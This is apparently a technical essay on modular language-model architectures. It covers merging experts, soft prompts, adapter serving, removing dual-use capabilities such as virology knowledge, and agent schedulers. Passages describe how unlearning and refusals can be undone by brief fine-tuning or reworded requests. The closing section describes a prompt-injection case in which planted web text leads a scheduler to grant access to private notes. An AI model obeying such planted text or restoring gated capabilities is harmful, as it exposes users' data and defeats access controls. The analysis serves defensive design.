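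Shi and colleagues had found a wider gap, with Branch-Train-MiX scoring 40.0 and their own method 47.8. But they let Branch-Train-MiX train only on public data after the merge, in keeping with the restrictions they were studying, whereas the original version continues training on everyone's data.

BAR is also meant to preserve the starting model's abilities. Knowledge and reasoning scores stayed level, but chat fell from 48.9 to 38.7, a larger loss than under either kind of retraining. Most of this loss had already appeared when each expert was paired only with the anchor, with chat scores between 38.1 and 42.5. Freezing the anchor's weights therefore did not preserve its behavior. The router mixes the new experts' output with the anchor's, and training also changed some of the layers around the anchor.

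Upgrades worked better. The researchers first built the model with a code expert trained on older data, then replaced only that expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning. The code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9. Chat rose by 1.9 points, and no other category changed by more than half a point. Adding reinforcement learning to the math expert similarly raised the merged model's math score by 13 points. This is good evidence that experts can be maintained separately, at least among domains as distinct as these four.

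### The cost of adding ten domains

Suppose that training one domain costs one unit, and that a developer adds ten domains one at a time. If the developer retrains on everything at each step, the first step costs 1 unit, the second 2, and the tenth 10:

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = \frac{10 \times 11}{2} = 55$$

Suppose a developer adds ten domains one at a time, and each domain takes one unit of training. Retraining on all the domains so far at each step takes 55 units in total, while training only the new part takes 10. For twenty domains, the totals are 210 and 20. Improving one of the ten domains later takes 10 units with joint retraining and 1 without. With joint retraining, the developer must also rebalance the domains' data, which usually takes several attempts.

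These totals favor the modular method because they leave out some of the compute it needs. Each BAR expert trains as a model with two experts per layer, which Morrison and colleagues say takes moderately more compute than training a plain 7-billion-parameter model. The router also needs retraining after every change. This takes little data, but the data come from every domain, so the amount of retraining grows with the number of domains.

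Each added part also increases the computation needed to run the model. BAR scores 48.2 with four of its five experts active but 36.8 with three, and its math score falls from 55.1 to 19.5. The math expert and the anchor scored 55.8 as a separate model, so in principle a math question shouldn't need so many experts. The router probably fails to rank the right expert first. Until someone fixes this, a model with ten domains may have to run most of its experts for every token. FlexOlmo has a similar problem. When Shi and colleagues added a math and a code expert to a stronger public model, the result beat a conventional model with equal training computation, 52.8 to 49.8, but needed 2.5 times as much computation to run. For a model with many users, the extra computation could outweigh the savings in training.

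Replacing the anchor means retraining every expert, which can cancel the savings altogether. If the developer replaces it once, after the tenth domain, the modular total rises from 10 units to 20, while the total for joint retraining rises from 55 to 65. But if the developer replaces it with every new domain, the modular total is also 55. A developer who can wait and train all ten domains at once needs 10 units with either method. The modular method therefore saves the most when new domains arrive often and the base model seldom changes.

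### Parts that sit in the model's input

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add parts to a model without changing its weights, using soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of vectors placed in the model's input where token embeddings would normally go. The vectors need not correspond to any words. Training adjusts them until the frozen model behaves as desired.

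The method starts with a frozen model and a teacher, an expert in one domain that was trained from that model by reinforcement learning. The teacher answers questions in its domain, and a checking program discards the wrong answers. The researchers then train a prompt of 256 vectors so that the frozen model gives high probability to the remaining answers. To combine several domains, they place the prompts one after another in the input, with no router or joint training.

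A prompt trained in this way recovered at least 90 percent of its teacher's improvement in 22 of 23 tests on math, code and agent tasks. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best version of each prompt using the same benchmarks they report.

The combination test added four trained prompts to a model with 4 billion parameters, one each for instruction following, science, code and mathematics, in that order. The average over the four domains rose with each addition, from 50.41 without prompts to 60.99, 61.67, 63.67 and 67.83. Sending each benchmark to its own teacher gave 66.61. Retraining one model to imitate all four teachers gave 67.79, almost the same as the combined prompts.

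Although the average score rose, scores in some domains fell. Adding the code prompt lowered the instruction-following score from 66.71 to 64.58, though adding the math prompt afterwards raised it to 68.42. The math prompt lowered the code score by 1.87 points. It also accounted for much of the gain in science, where removing it lowered the score by 6.54 points. The prompts are easy to add and remove, but they also affect domains other than their own, so a developer who adds a part has to retest the old domains as well as the new one.

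The researchers train each prompt alone, but it later has other prompts in front of it. To prepare it for this, they put a stretch of unrelated tokens before it in half of the training examples. With everything else kept equal, this raised the combined average from 64.50 to 66.60. They also tried training each new prompt with the earlier ones already in place. This gave a lower average at every step than using unrelated tokens, and ended at 65.17. In this experiment, at least, a part combined better with others when it was trained against the fixed base and varied surroundings than when it was trained with the particular parts it would join.

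Ordinary weight merging also worked in this study. Task arithmetic scored 67.27, and a refined version called TIES scored 67.47. The same general approach had reduced the BAR models' score to 6.5. The models and tests differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but how far the weights drifted during training may explain the gap. The four teachers differed from their common starting model only by reinforcement learning, whereas the math and code copies in the BAR test had also been through mid-training. Separately trained models can still be merged, depending on how far training moves their weights.

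It is less clear that soft prompts can carry large amounts of new knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that the math prompt they examined mainly made the model question and check its intermediate results, which changes how the model uses what it already knows. A prompt might serve as the research assistant's code module if the language core had already learned to program in pretraining. But a virology module has to supply facts that the core lacks, and none of the experiments tested whether a prompt can do that. The combination test also covered only one base model and four domains. Each additional prompt takes up 256 positions in the context.

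### How independent the parts are

"Independently trained" describes how the teams work better than it describes the weights they produce. With FlexOlmo, each owner can train at any time without other owners' data. BAR requires more cooperation because whoever trains the router needs a sample of data from every domain. Teams also have to mix the starting model's general fine-tuning data into their own. A math expert fine-tuned only on math data scored 25.8 overall and 15.7 on chat. With the general data added, it scored 36.8 overall and 40.9 on chat.

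All of these methods depend on one exact version of a shared base model. Another network with the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size would not work, because its training would have given the positions in the hidden state different meanings. FlexOlmo's experts rely on particular attention blocks, and its router rows are comparable only because everyone kept the same public row. Zhang and colleagues note that their prompts work only with the model they were made for and must be retrained for any other. A fault in the base model can therefore reach every part built on it.

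If the company replaces the research assistant's language core with a newer model, it can keep the tool runner, because the runner exchanges only text and files with the core. The code and virology modules would need retraining, and each module's team would still need to have the data, staff and computing power to do it. If the virology team has since lost the right to use its data, the upgraded assistant will have no virology module.

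## Loading and removing parts of a trained model

Once the virology team has trained its module, the company must load it only for cleared users. It must also know that removing the module removes the ability, because an assistant that gives no useful answer to a virology question may still have the knowledge and not use it.

### Four ways an ability can be missing

If four versions of the language core all fail to explain why a laboratory step went wrong, they can look identical to the user but differ in how easily someone could restore the ability.

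| State of the ability | What the developer did | What brings it back |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Left virology texts out of the training data | Training on virology texts |
| Unloaded | Trained the knowledge into a module and took the module out | Loading the module, or training on virology texts |
| Suppressed | Trained a finished model to do badly on virology | A little training, because much of the knowledge is still in the weights |
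| Refused | Trained the model to decline such requests | A request worded to get around the refusal, or a little training |

Unlearning trains a model further to suppress knowledge, but usually falls short of removing it. To check whether virology knowledge is absent or only suppressed, a tester briefly fine-tunes the model on a small sample of virology text. If performance quickly returns to its old level, the knowledge was still in the model.

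Requests can't reach an unloaded module, but someone who has copied the company's disks can load it. A developer who publishes a model's weights would therefore have to delete the module from the published files. Roland and colleagues suggest using their method for this.

### Serving many adapters from one base model

Adapters show what loading involves in practice. The simplest way to use one is to add *BA* to the base weights *W* before the model runs, which costs no extra computation per token. But every request that the server processes together then gets the same adapter. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, kept the two parts separate:

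$$(W + BA)\,x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

The server computes *Wx*, the part that takes the most compute, for all users' requests at once, then adds each user's own *B*(*Ax*). Users with different adapters can therefore share one copy of the base model.

The server keeps all the adapters in its main memory and copies only those that the current batch of requests needs into the graphics processor's much smaller memory. While that batch runs, the server checks the queue and fetches the adapters for the next batch. The adapters share the graphics processor's limited memory with the cache, which holds intermediate results for every token already in the context. S-LoRA keeps both in one pool of equal-sized pages, so an adapter table of rank 16 (the number of columns in *B*) takes up as many pages as a cached table for 16 tokens. Sheng and colleagues used S-LoRA to serve thousands of adapters from a single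 graphics processor, with up to four times the throughput of the widely used serving program vLLM when it had simple adapter support.

Apple put adapters on phones and computers. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a shared model of about 3 billion parameters, with adapters for Apple's own features. The model is compressed to 2 bits per weight, which comes to roughly 750 megabytes. Outside developers could train adapters too, and each took about 160 megabytes, according to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*. One copy of the model with ten adapters of that size needs about 2.4 gigabytes, compared with 7.5 gigabytes for ten separate copies of the model.

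The time needed to swap in a part is roughly its size divided by the transfer speed. At an assumed 2 gigabytes per second, a 160-megabyte adapter loads in 0.08 seconds. That is a short wait for a user opening a new app, but far too long to repeat for every token.

Developers had to train a new adapter for each version of Apple's base model, and they needed Apple's permission to deploy one. Apple has since ended the programme. Version 27 of its operating systems no longer supports these adapters, according to a reply on its developer forum under the heading *Adapter Training Toolkit*. Before loading a module from outside, an operator should check who made it and that nobody has altered it since, because a module from an untrusted source can change the model's behaviour in ways not described on its label.

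In June 2026 Apple announced an on-device model with 20 billion parameters, too many for a phone's working memory. The whole model is therefore kept in flash memory, the slower storage that also holds the user's files. A small block processes the prompt and selects a set of experts to be copied into working memory, where a group of shared experts always stays. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at a time. An ordinary mixture of experts picks new experts for every token, and flash memory is too slow for that, so Apple's model selects experts for the whole prompt and revises the selection only occasionally during the answer. Apple's announcement gives no loading times. If the weights took 2 bits each, as in the 2025 model, loading a billion of them at 2 gigabytes per second would take about an eighth of a second.

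Apple's model loads experts to save memory, and it chooses them by what the prompt seems to need. For access control, the scheduler has to choose parts by the user's permissions. Unloading a part also doesn't undo what it has already done. Removing the virology module halfway through a conversation leaves the text it helped write in the context and the results computed with it in the cache. A user without clearance therefore has to start with an empty context and cache.

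### How GRAM decides where knowledge goes

Removing a part of a model removes an ability only if training has put the ability in that part. GRAM does this with gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and others described in 2024. For each text, the training program computes a gradient, the set of changes to make to the model's weights. In gradient routing, the text's label determines which of those changes the program makes.

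In the main experiment, the small blocks beside each layer's large core block are modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The layer adds the outputs of those that are switched on to the core's output. In use, the operator sets the switches. During training, the label on each batch of text sets them and also determines which weights change:

| Training text | What runs | What changes |
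|---|---|---|
| General | The core; in 20 percent of batches also one module picked at random | Everything that runs |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module every time; the core and the other shared weights in half of the batches |

Out of 100 virology batches, all 100 update the virology module, about 50 also update the core's shared weights, and none updates the other three modules. The core therefore learns from virology text, but less than it otherwise would, partly because about half of the batches don't update it. The virology module also runs on every virology batch, so the core has no error left to correct where the module already predicts well.

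### Measuring what is left

Prediction loss is an awkward measure of removal, because it falls more and more slowly as training goes on. A small difference in loss can stand for a great deal of training. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into training time. They train an ordinary network, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each subject as it learns. The compute ratio of a model *M* on a subject *D* is

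$$\text{CR}(M, D) = \frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(\text{baseline}, D)\big)}$$

where *ℓ* is the final loss and *L*⁻¹ gives the training step at which the baseline reached that loss.

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology text after *s* steps is 10 × *s*^(−0.1). It finishes with a loss of 3.98. With the virology module off, the modular network has a loss of 4.19, which the baseline reached at step 6,000. The compute ratio is therefore 0.6, even though the two losses differ by only 5 percent.

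Much of any virology paper is ordinary English, which a model can predict well without having seen such a paper. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model can still do 60 percent of virology tasks. The useful comparison is with a filtered model, one trained without virology.

Roland and colleagues made this comparison first on a small scale, with a 26-million-parameter network and two million synthetic children's stories sorted into 48 topics. Four of the topics, including encounters with aliens, had their own modules. The table gives compute ratios. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic.

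| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered training data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered base model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The unlearning method trained a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens whenever an unwanted topic came up. Brief fine-tuning restored the model's knowledge of the topic almost to the baseline, so the method had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. GRAM recovered no more than the filtered models, which had never been trained on the removed topics.

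In one sample, a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring outside his home. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. The story was still fluent when the module was off, but Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields instead of an alien.

When virology-style batches never changed the shared weights, performance on the same stories fell to 0.69 for the removed topics but reached only 0.88 for the kept ones. Letting those batches always change the shared weights raised performance to 1.04 for the kept topics, but also to 0.89 for the removed ones, so a developer has to choose between more complete removal and a better model. When general training used no random modules, general performance was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never run on general text. When every general batch included a random module,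 the core came to depend on having one, and general performance fell to 0.79 with all modules off.

### The experiment with dual-use subjects

The larger test used 800-million-parameter networks trained on 16 billion tokens of general text (educational web pages, scientific papers and non-Lisp code) and about 40 million tokens for each of the four special subjects. Lisp represented a company's private code. The general scientific papers went through the same conversion as the virology papers, so formatting couldn't explain a difference between the two.

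Roland and colleagues compared five capability profiles: the core alone, and the core with each of four modules. Filtering needed a separate training run for each profile, while GRAM produced all five in one run with the same total computation as the baseline. GRAM came close to the filtered models on general text, the subjects kept and the subjects removed. With the virology module on, it reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology. An operator can also turn a module up gradually by setting its switch between 0 and 1. As the value increases, ability in the module's subject rises steadily, while performance on general text stays level.

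Unlearning again appeared to work until the researchers fine-tuned the model, which reversed most of the unlearning. The fine-tuning used about half a million tokens per subject, 1.3 percent of the amount used to train the network on that subject, and repeated them up to 200 times. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as the filtered models did.

Adapters performed about as well as GRAM when the researchers trained a base model on general text only, froze it and trained one adapter for each subject. The special subjects made up only 1 percent of the training data, which the researchers say favours adapters, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict their warning that adapters may be too small for knowledge on the scale of pretraining.

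### Sixteen profiles from one run

One GRAM training run covers all 2⁴ = 16 capability profiles, because each of the four modules can be on or off. A researcher cleared for virology and cybersecurity gets the core and those two modules, while the nuclear and Lisp modules stay off.

This works only if the modules don't interfere with each other. GRAM was as good at virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone. The adapters got worse in every category when the researchers added all four together. The published comparisons cover six of the sixteen profiles, those with no module, one module or all four. The other ten, with two or three modules, probably work too, since all four work together, but a developer would want to test them.

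Adapters might interfere with each other because each is trained separately to correct the same frozen base model. If the virology and nuclear adapters both learn to adjust the base model to the style of scientific papers, adding both applies the adjustment twice. Later layers then receive hidden states unlike any that occurred while either adapter was being trained.

The same argument applies to GRAM, whose training never switched on all the modules together, so its different result is puzzling. GRAM's core may learn to work with modules switched on because the shared weights keep changing while the modules train, and because general text sometimes runs with a random module on. Soft prompts likewise combined better when Zhang and colleagues had trained them behind unrelated tokens. But nobody has tested this explanation for GRAM, and Roland and colleagues say they can't clearly explain the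 difference. They did find that, in networks of 100 million parameters, GRAM kept and removed abilities about equally well when adapters replaced its small feed-forward blocks. This points to the training method, rather than the shape of the parts, as the reason for the difference, although the test did not measure how well several parts combine.

More modules also seem feasible. When the number of removable topics in the stories experiment rose from four to twenty, with the same total training, general performance stayed at about 0.88 and performance on the kept topics at about 0.9. Removal became slightly less complete, probably because each module had less text to learn from. A module that is off adds no computation but still takes up storage.

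### Missing labels and larger networks

All of this assumes correctly labelled training text, which is unrealistic for trillions of tokens from the web. Roland and colleagues therefore removed half of the labels and trained networks of 400 million parameters. Filtering has to treat unlabelled text as general, so the filtered model learned virology from the unlabelled papers. Its compute ratio on the removed subjects, where lower means better removal, was 0.85. The adapter method, which starts from the same kind of base model, also scored 0.85. GRAM scored 0.60 and lost little on general text (0.96 against 0.99).

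For unlabelled text, GRAM runs all the modules and lets all the weights change. The researchers suspect an effect called absorption, in which an unlabelled virology paper mostly changes the virology module because training on labelled papers has already made that module good at virology and responsive to such text. This would be a large practical advantage if it holds up. However, to get the result, the researchers had to shrink the core slightly and the modules a lot. They also tested only the profile with every module off, so it is still unknown how much virology such a network can do with the virology module on.

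The networks in the scaling test ranged from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on more data. As the networks grew, the virology profile stayed close to the baseline on general text and on virology, while the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell. The filtered models followed the same trend. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small network mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, while a large network also learns the facts of a subject, which it can only get from text about that subject.

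Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with size, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The attack used the same half a million tokens at every size. That was about 22 percent of the text the smallest network would have seen on a subject in training, but only about 0.2 percent for the largest. Larger networks may therefore have faced a weaker attack relative to what they had to relearn. The results for the two largest sizes also come from a single training run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did suspiciously well on virology, which the researchers attributed to a change in how they combined gradients at that size.

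### Removing a whole task

*MoTE* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides a network by task rather than by subject. The model answers five kinds of question about instructional videos, such as which step a clip shows, which step comes next and what the person is making. Every layer has one shared expert and one expert for each task. A request goes through the shared expert and the same task's expert in every layer. If a request has no task label, a small text-matching model compares it with a short description of each expert and picks the closest.

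To withdraw a task, the operator deletes its expert from every layer and removes its description from the list. The researchers started with an expert for recognizing steps, added the other four one at a time with everything else frozen, and then removed them in reverse order. Accuracy at recognizing steps stayed at 63.1 percent throughout because those requests never pass through the other experts. With freezing, the five tasks averaged 61.0 percent, slightly below the 62.9 percent they averaged when the researchers trained all the experts together.

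Deleting an expert trained this way returns the network exactly to its earlier state, because training on the expert's task never changed the shared weights. This is much like a data owner withdrawing an expert from FlexOlmo. In the jointly trained version, training on the task also changes the shared weights, so deleting the expert removes less of the task's effect.

Even a clean deletion may not remove the ability. Ali and colleagues list the withdrawn tasks as absent and report no scores for them. Suppose an operator deletes only the expert that predicts the next step of a procedure. Another expert forecasts all the remaining steps, including the next one. The text matcher always picks the closest remaining description, even if none fits, so a question about the next step might well go to the forecasting expert and get a good answer. The operator would have to test the remaining experts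 on the withdrawn questions to find out, and add a rule that rejects requests without a matching expert.

### Overlap, relearning and later training

Knowledge that serves two purposes is harder to divide than tasks. Suppose the company wants to give vaccine developers everything they need except methods for making a virus more dangerous. It creates one module for vaccines and one for pathogens, and has to label a paper on how a virus escapes antibodies. If the paper goes only to the pathogen module, the vaccine developers lose knowledge they need. If it goes to both modules, or to the core, people without clearance for the pathogen module also have it. Better routing can't solve this, because the same facts are useful for both purposes.

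GRAM's virology module learned from general virology papers, without any such division, and seems to hold the field's ordinary knowledge. When the researchers switched it off and tested a sentence about dormant herpes virus, the loss rose mainly on words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral". They chose the sentence as an illustration, but any virologist uses these words. Switching off the module also keeps this knowledge from people with good intentions, so the company would still need to decide who gets clearance.

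Removal also doesn't prevent relearning. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text or computing power than in their test could partly restore a removed subject, even in a filtered model. A company can block this route by keeping its weights private and offering no fine-tuning. If it publishes the weights, the absence of a module only makes the ability harder to recover. The half-million-token test doesn't show how much harder recovery would be for a determined group with a full library of virology papers.

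Post-training could undo the separation even without an attacker. None of the GRAM networks went through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether these steps would strengthen or weaken the separation. To turn the language core into a usable assistant, the company would fine-tune it on good answers to all kinds of questions, including some about viruses. If all the weights could change, some of that virology would end up in the shared weights, where it can't be switched off. Freezing the shared weights would prevent this, but when Morrison and colleagues did so, their math expert stopped improving in reinforcement learning.

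The company could instead continue the routing during post-training, so that answers about viruses change only the virology module. It could also leave such answers out of the general fine-tuning and train the module on them separately. Both options again depend on good labels, and reinforcement learning makes labelling harder because the model writes the training text. Either way, the company has to repeat the removal test on the finished assistant, with the module off and after a round of fine-tuning, because the earlier result came from the pretrained network, whose weights post-training has changed.

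## The scheduler that decides which part runs

Keeping the virology module away from uncleared users depends on the component that loads it. In the research assistant this is the scheduler, and loading is one of five powers it may hold:

- choosing which part runs next
- granting that part time and memory
- interrupting a running part and resuming it later
- loading and unloading modules
- granting access, for instance to one user's notes or one web address

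These powers need not belong to a single program. In an ordinary operating system, the scheduler only shares out processor time, while other components manage memory and permissions. A faulty program that only sets the order of work can waste hours, but if it also grants access, it can expose private notes.

Routers and planners make choices too, but about different things.

| Component | What it chooses | When | Basis for the choice |
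|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Experts inside one network | For every token, in every layer | Weights learned in training |
| Planner | Goals and steps | When a request arrives or a step fails | The content of the task |
| Scheduler | Which program runs, with what resources and access | When a part starts, finishes or uses up its time | Priorities, limits and permissions |

The selector in Apple's newer on-device model loads experts from storage, as a scheduler does, but picks them by the content of the prompt, as a router does.

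### Hearsay-II and its blackboard

Hearsay-II, a speech program from the 1970s, had a scheduler that rated every pending action. The program answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Each of its specialist programs, called knowledge sources, had a condition that described when it could help and an action that made the contribution. One knowledge source proposed syllables from segments of sound, another proposed words from syllables, and another checked whether a series of words was grammatical.

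The knowledge sources communicated by reading and writing guesses, called hypotheses, in a shared database called the blackboard, and never called each other directly. The blackboard arranged the hypotheses in levels, from segments of sound up to phrases, and recorded each one's position in the utterance and its credibility rating.

A single new hypothesis could trigger many knowledge sources, and running them all would have overwhelmed the computer. The scheduler therefore calculated a priority for each waiting activity and ran the one with the highest. A knowledge source's condition program passed the scheduler a list of the hypotheses that had triggered the action and its probable effects. The scheduler based the priority on this information and on the state of the blackboard, such as the credibility and length of the best hypotheses so far.

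Erman and colleagues follow the system through the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" At one point it had correctly recognized "and Feldman" at the end of the recording. The next cycle on this phrase went roughly as follows:

1. The phrase met the condition of the knowledge source that predicts neighbouring words, so that action was waiting in the queue.
2. The scheduler compared the priorities of all waiting activities and picked this one.
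3. The action listed 100 words that the grammar allowed before "and Feldman". A second knowledge source compared them with the sound and rejected 76. "Feigenbaum" had the best rating of the rest, at 80.
4. A monitoring program registered the changes to the blackboard and queued the knowledge sources they concerned, including one that joins words to phrases.

Near the start of the recording, the wrong word "Reddy" had a rating of 85. The scheduler still gave priority to extending "Feigenbaum", because that word is much longer and so accounts for more of the sound. A few steps later, the system joined "are any" to "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", which completed the question.

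In one experiment, Hearsay-II had a word-for-word error rate of 29 percent when it scheduled work by priority and 48 percent when it ran everything that was ready. Scheduling by priority also took less than half the processing time. But priorities were harmful at the lower levels, where the ratings were poor. Correct words ranked on average between fourth and fifth among some twenty competitors, and about a quarter of the spoken words were missing from the initial list. Hearsay-II therefore used a fixed order up to the word level and priorities only above it.

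Hearsay-II's scheduler had no built-in knowledge of particular knowledge sources, so developers could add or replace them easily. The first complete set, in January 1976, got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of 250 words. A substantially different set was ready by September, and by the end of the year the system misinterpreted 9 percent of sentences with the full vocabulary, in a test of 23 utterances by one speaker. HWIM, a rival system, had a scheduler designed around its specific parts. One version could guarantee that the first complete sentence it found was the best it would find. Hearsay-II had no such guarantee and needed a rule of thumb for when to stop searching.

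Another rival, HARPY, replaced most of the separate parts with a single network of 15,000 nodes. Compiling the grammar, pronunciations and rules for joining words into this network took 13 hours of processing. On the same tasks and test data, HARPY was faster and more accurate than Hearsay-II, though Hearsay-II's more modular design was easier to change. Erman and colleagues attribute HARPY's better performance partly to more tuning and better rules for joining words, but also to its efficiency, which let it search more possibilities before discarding any. They conclude that separate parts are most useful while developers are still working out how to solve a problem, and that once a good method exists, compiling it into one structure can work better.

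### What the blackboard gave up

The blackboard kept knowledge sources independent of one another's code but did not isolate their data. *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving* (Fennell and Lesser, 1975) describes a system in which any process can read and write the blackboard. If the research assistant used a blackboard, the tool runner could read the user's private notes as easily as the language core could. A misleading entry by one part could also change what the scheduler ran next.

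Hearsay-II protected against accidental interference between processes. A process could lock an area of the blackboard while it worked there, and it could tag data it relied on so that it would be warned if another process changed them. These measures kept the data consistent, but they did not set permissions or hide data from any knowledge source.

Fennell and Lesser simulated a version of Hearsay-II on several processors and found that coordination took about half of the execution time. Eight processors ran 4.36 times as fast as one, but sixteen ran only 4.20 times as fast, largely because processes had to wait for each other's locks. A test without locks, and with all the input available at once, kept the equivalent of almost 12 processors busy. The shared workspace made the parts easy to write separately but limited how much they could do at the same time.

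The simulation also exposed a scheduling fault. An early version didn't raise the priority of a waiting condition program as relevant changes accumulated. Most processors had little to do for a long period, and then the program ran and started a great many knowledge sources at once. Raising the program's priority as it waited reduced the problem.

### OpenCog's CogServer

OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that Ben Goertzel pioneered, used a similar design. Its programs worked on a shared graph database called the AtomSpace, which had much the same role as the blackboard. According to an early message on OpenCog's mailing list, a program called the CogServer loaded the modules that an operator listed in its configuration file, such as those for attention, queries and storage.

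The CogServer also scheduled processes called MindAgents, which took turns working on the AtomSpace. Developers had to write each MindAgent to work in small steps, because one long step would delay the whole cycle. A developer on the OpenCog list suggested giving each MindAgent a profile of the operations it performs, such as adding or removing entries. The profile was meant for scheduling, but it could also serve as a list of permissions if the server refused every operation not listed in it.

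The CogServer has since become mainly a way to reach the AtomSpace over a network. OpenCog's description of version 3.2.0 covers command lines, data transfer and connections between databases, but does not mention MindAgents. The server can still load modules, but anyone who can connect to it can load any module or run any code. The developers say it isn't clear how to add security beyond admitting only trusted users.

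According to a copy of its main README, the wider OpenCog project has no single system to run, only subsystems that people can run individually or together. OpenCog shows that loadable modules around a shared database can stay in use for many years, but it is not evidence that a scheduler can turn them into a general intelligence.

### AIOS and the queue for a language model

Schedulers have become useful again because one language model may be shared by many agents, which are programs that use the model to carry out tasks. *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts a layer between the agents and the resources they use. This layer is modelled on the kernel, the central controlling program of an operating system. An agent cannot call the model or a tool directly. AIOS splits its request into system calls, small standard requests such as "generate text", "read memory" or "run a tool". The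 scheduler keeps a separate queue for each kind of resource, so one agent can search its stored files while another uses the model.

AIOS offers two simple scheduling policies. "First in, first out" completes requests in the order they arrive, while "round robin" gives each request a short turn and moves on to the next. Suppose three requests arrive almost together, the first needing 60 seconds and the others 10 each. Under first in, first out, they finish after 60, 70 and 80 seconds, or 70 on average. Under round robin with 10-second turns, the two short requests finish after 20 and 30 seconds and the long one after 80, or about 43 on average.

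Round robin requires the scheduler to stop a language model mid-answer. If AIOS can access only the model's text, it saves the words produced so far and later continues from them. If the model runs locally, AIOS can also save the intermediate state of the search for the next words. In one example from the paper, an agent asks whether it will rain at a flight's destination. AIOS interrupts the model partway through its answer, "Search weather in Paris", and later resumes at the same word.

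The research assistant's scheduler would also have to save which modules were loaded when it paused an answer. Otherwise, it might pause an answer to an uncleared user, load the virology module for someone else, and then resume the first answer with that module still loaded.

AIOS also checks a tool's input before running the tool. If too many agents are already using that tool, AIOS moves on to a request that can run. A separate access manager assigns agents to privilege groups and lets one agent read another's history only if the first belongs to the second's group. AIOS asks the user to confirm before an irreversible operation, such as deleting a file.

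Mei and colleagues measured the benefit by having up to 250 agents solve programming problems at once on a single graphics processor. The model had 8 billion parameters and could handle one request at a time. The table gives times in minutes, and 90 percent of the agents' waits were no longer than the time in the last column.

| Method | Total time | Average wait | 90th-percentile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
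| Without AIOS | 152.1 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| First in, first out | 74.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Round robin | 77.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

AIOS halved the total time. The largest gain in the paper, a 2.1-fold increase in system calls per second, came with Reflexion agents. But the baseline was weak because an agent without AIOS sent its prompt to the graphics processor, failed if the memory was full, and retried until it succeeded. The comparison mostly shows that queuing requests is better than repeated failure. A serving program such as vLLM, which already queues requests, would have been a harder test.

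Round robin was slightly slower overall than first in, first out because switching between requests takes time, but it shortened the longest waits. Agents' success rates stayed the same or rose a little with AIOS. Mei and colleagues attribute this to clearer prompts and the checks on tools, so it is little evidence about the effect of scheduling. They tested success, speed and scale, but not whether a hostile agent could get around the access manager.

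### Agents as operating-system processes

An ordinary operating system already has a scheduler, memory protection and permissions. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) uses these directly by making every agent a process on a Unix-like system. The kernel gives the agent an identity, keeps its memory separate and can stop it or limit its resources. The agent receives its task when it starts, reads its input from one channel and writes its result to another. An exit code reports success or failure, so a command line can connect several agents and run the next one only if the last one succeeded.

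Each agent consists of a host and a guest. The host is a conventional program of about 3,100 lines that stores the conversation, runs commands and manages child processes. The guest is a language model, usually on a remote server, that chooses at each step whether to run a command, start a child agent, restart with an empty context or exit. On long tasks, the agent can free up context by saving a summary of its progress and restarting on the same task. AIOS, by contrast, restores an interrupted answer exactly.

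The kernel schedules processes on the host but not work on the remote model, where most of the computation happens. It can stop a runaway agent, but it cannot divide the model's time between the planner and the language core. AIOS and Quine therefore deal with different parts of the problem.

Quine's agents have separate memory, but they share the file system unless an operator sets up separate views of it. Child agents also receive copies of their parent's environment variables, which are settings that may include passwords. The host has no rules about particular tasks, so it runs the commands the model picks, within the limits the operator has set. If those limits let the tool runner read the user's notes, running it in its own process doesn't protect the notes. Ke presents Quine as a design and doesn't claim that its agents perform better than others.

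### Fixed rules or learned judgment

AIOS and the kernel under Quine allocate resources among agents that have already decided what to ask for. Neither works out what a task needs. In the research assistant, some component has to decide whether a request needs another module, a longer run or access to more data.

Suppose the company gives its scheduler fixed rules. A request with a link goes to the tool runner, a request with data goes to the code module, and a script may run for up to ten minutes. Only cleared users can use the virology module. An auditor can read these rules and predict what the scheduler will do in any situation.

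Now the user asks whether a programming mistake could explain the influenza paper's result. To find out, the assistant needs the paper's original program, which is at an address outside the permitted list, her notes on an earlier paper and a two-hour simulation. The scheduler blocks the address and stops the simulation after ten minutes, just as it would stop an endless loop. The company can add a rule for this case, but the next unfamiliar task may need something else. This weakness matters for an AGI because it is supposed to handle tasks that nobody listed in advance.

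A learned scheduler, perhaps another copy of the language core, could read the script and its progress reports and give the simulation more time if it seems to be making progress. But it would have to read text from the other parts, including text that came from the web. An attacker might plant a claim in that text that the simulation needs the user's notes and an outside address, and the claim would reach the only component able to grant access to both. Confining the tool runner doesn't help if a web page can cause the scheduler to lift the confinement.

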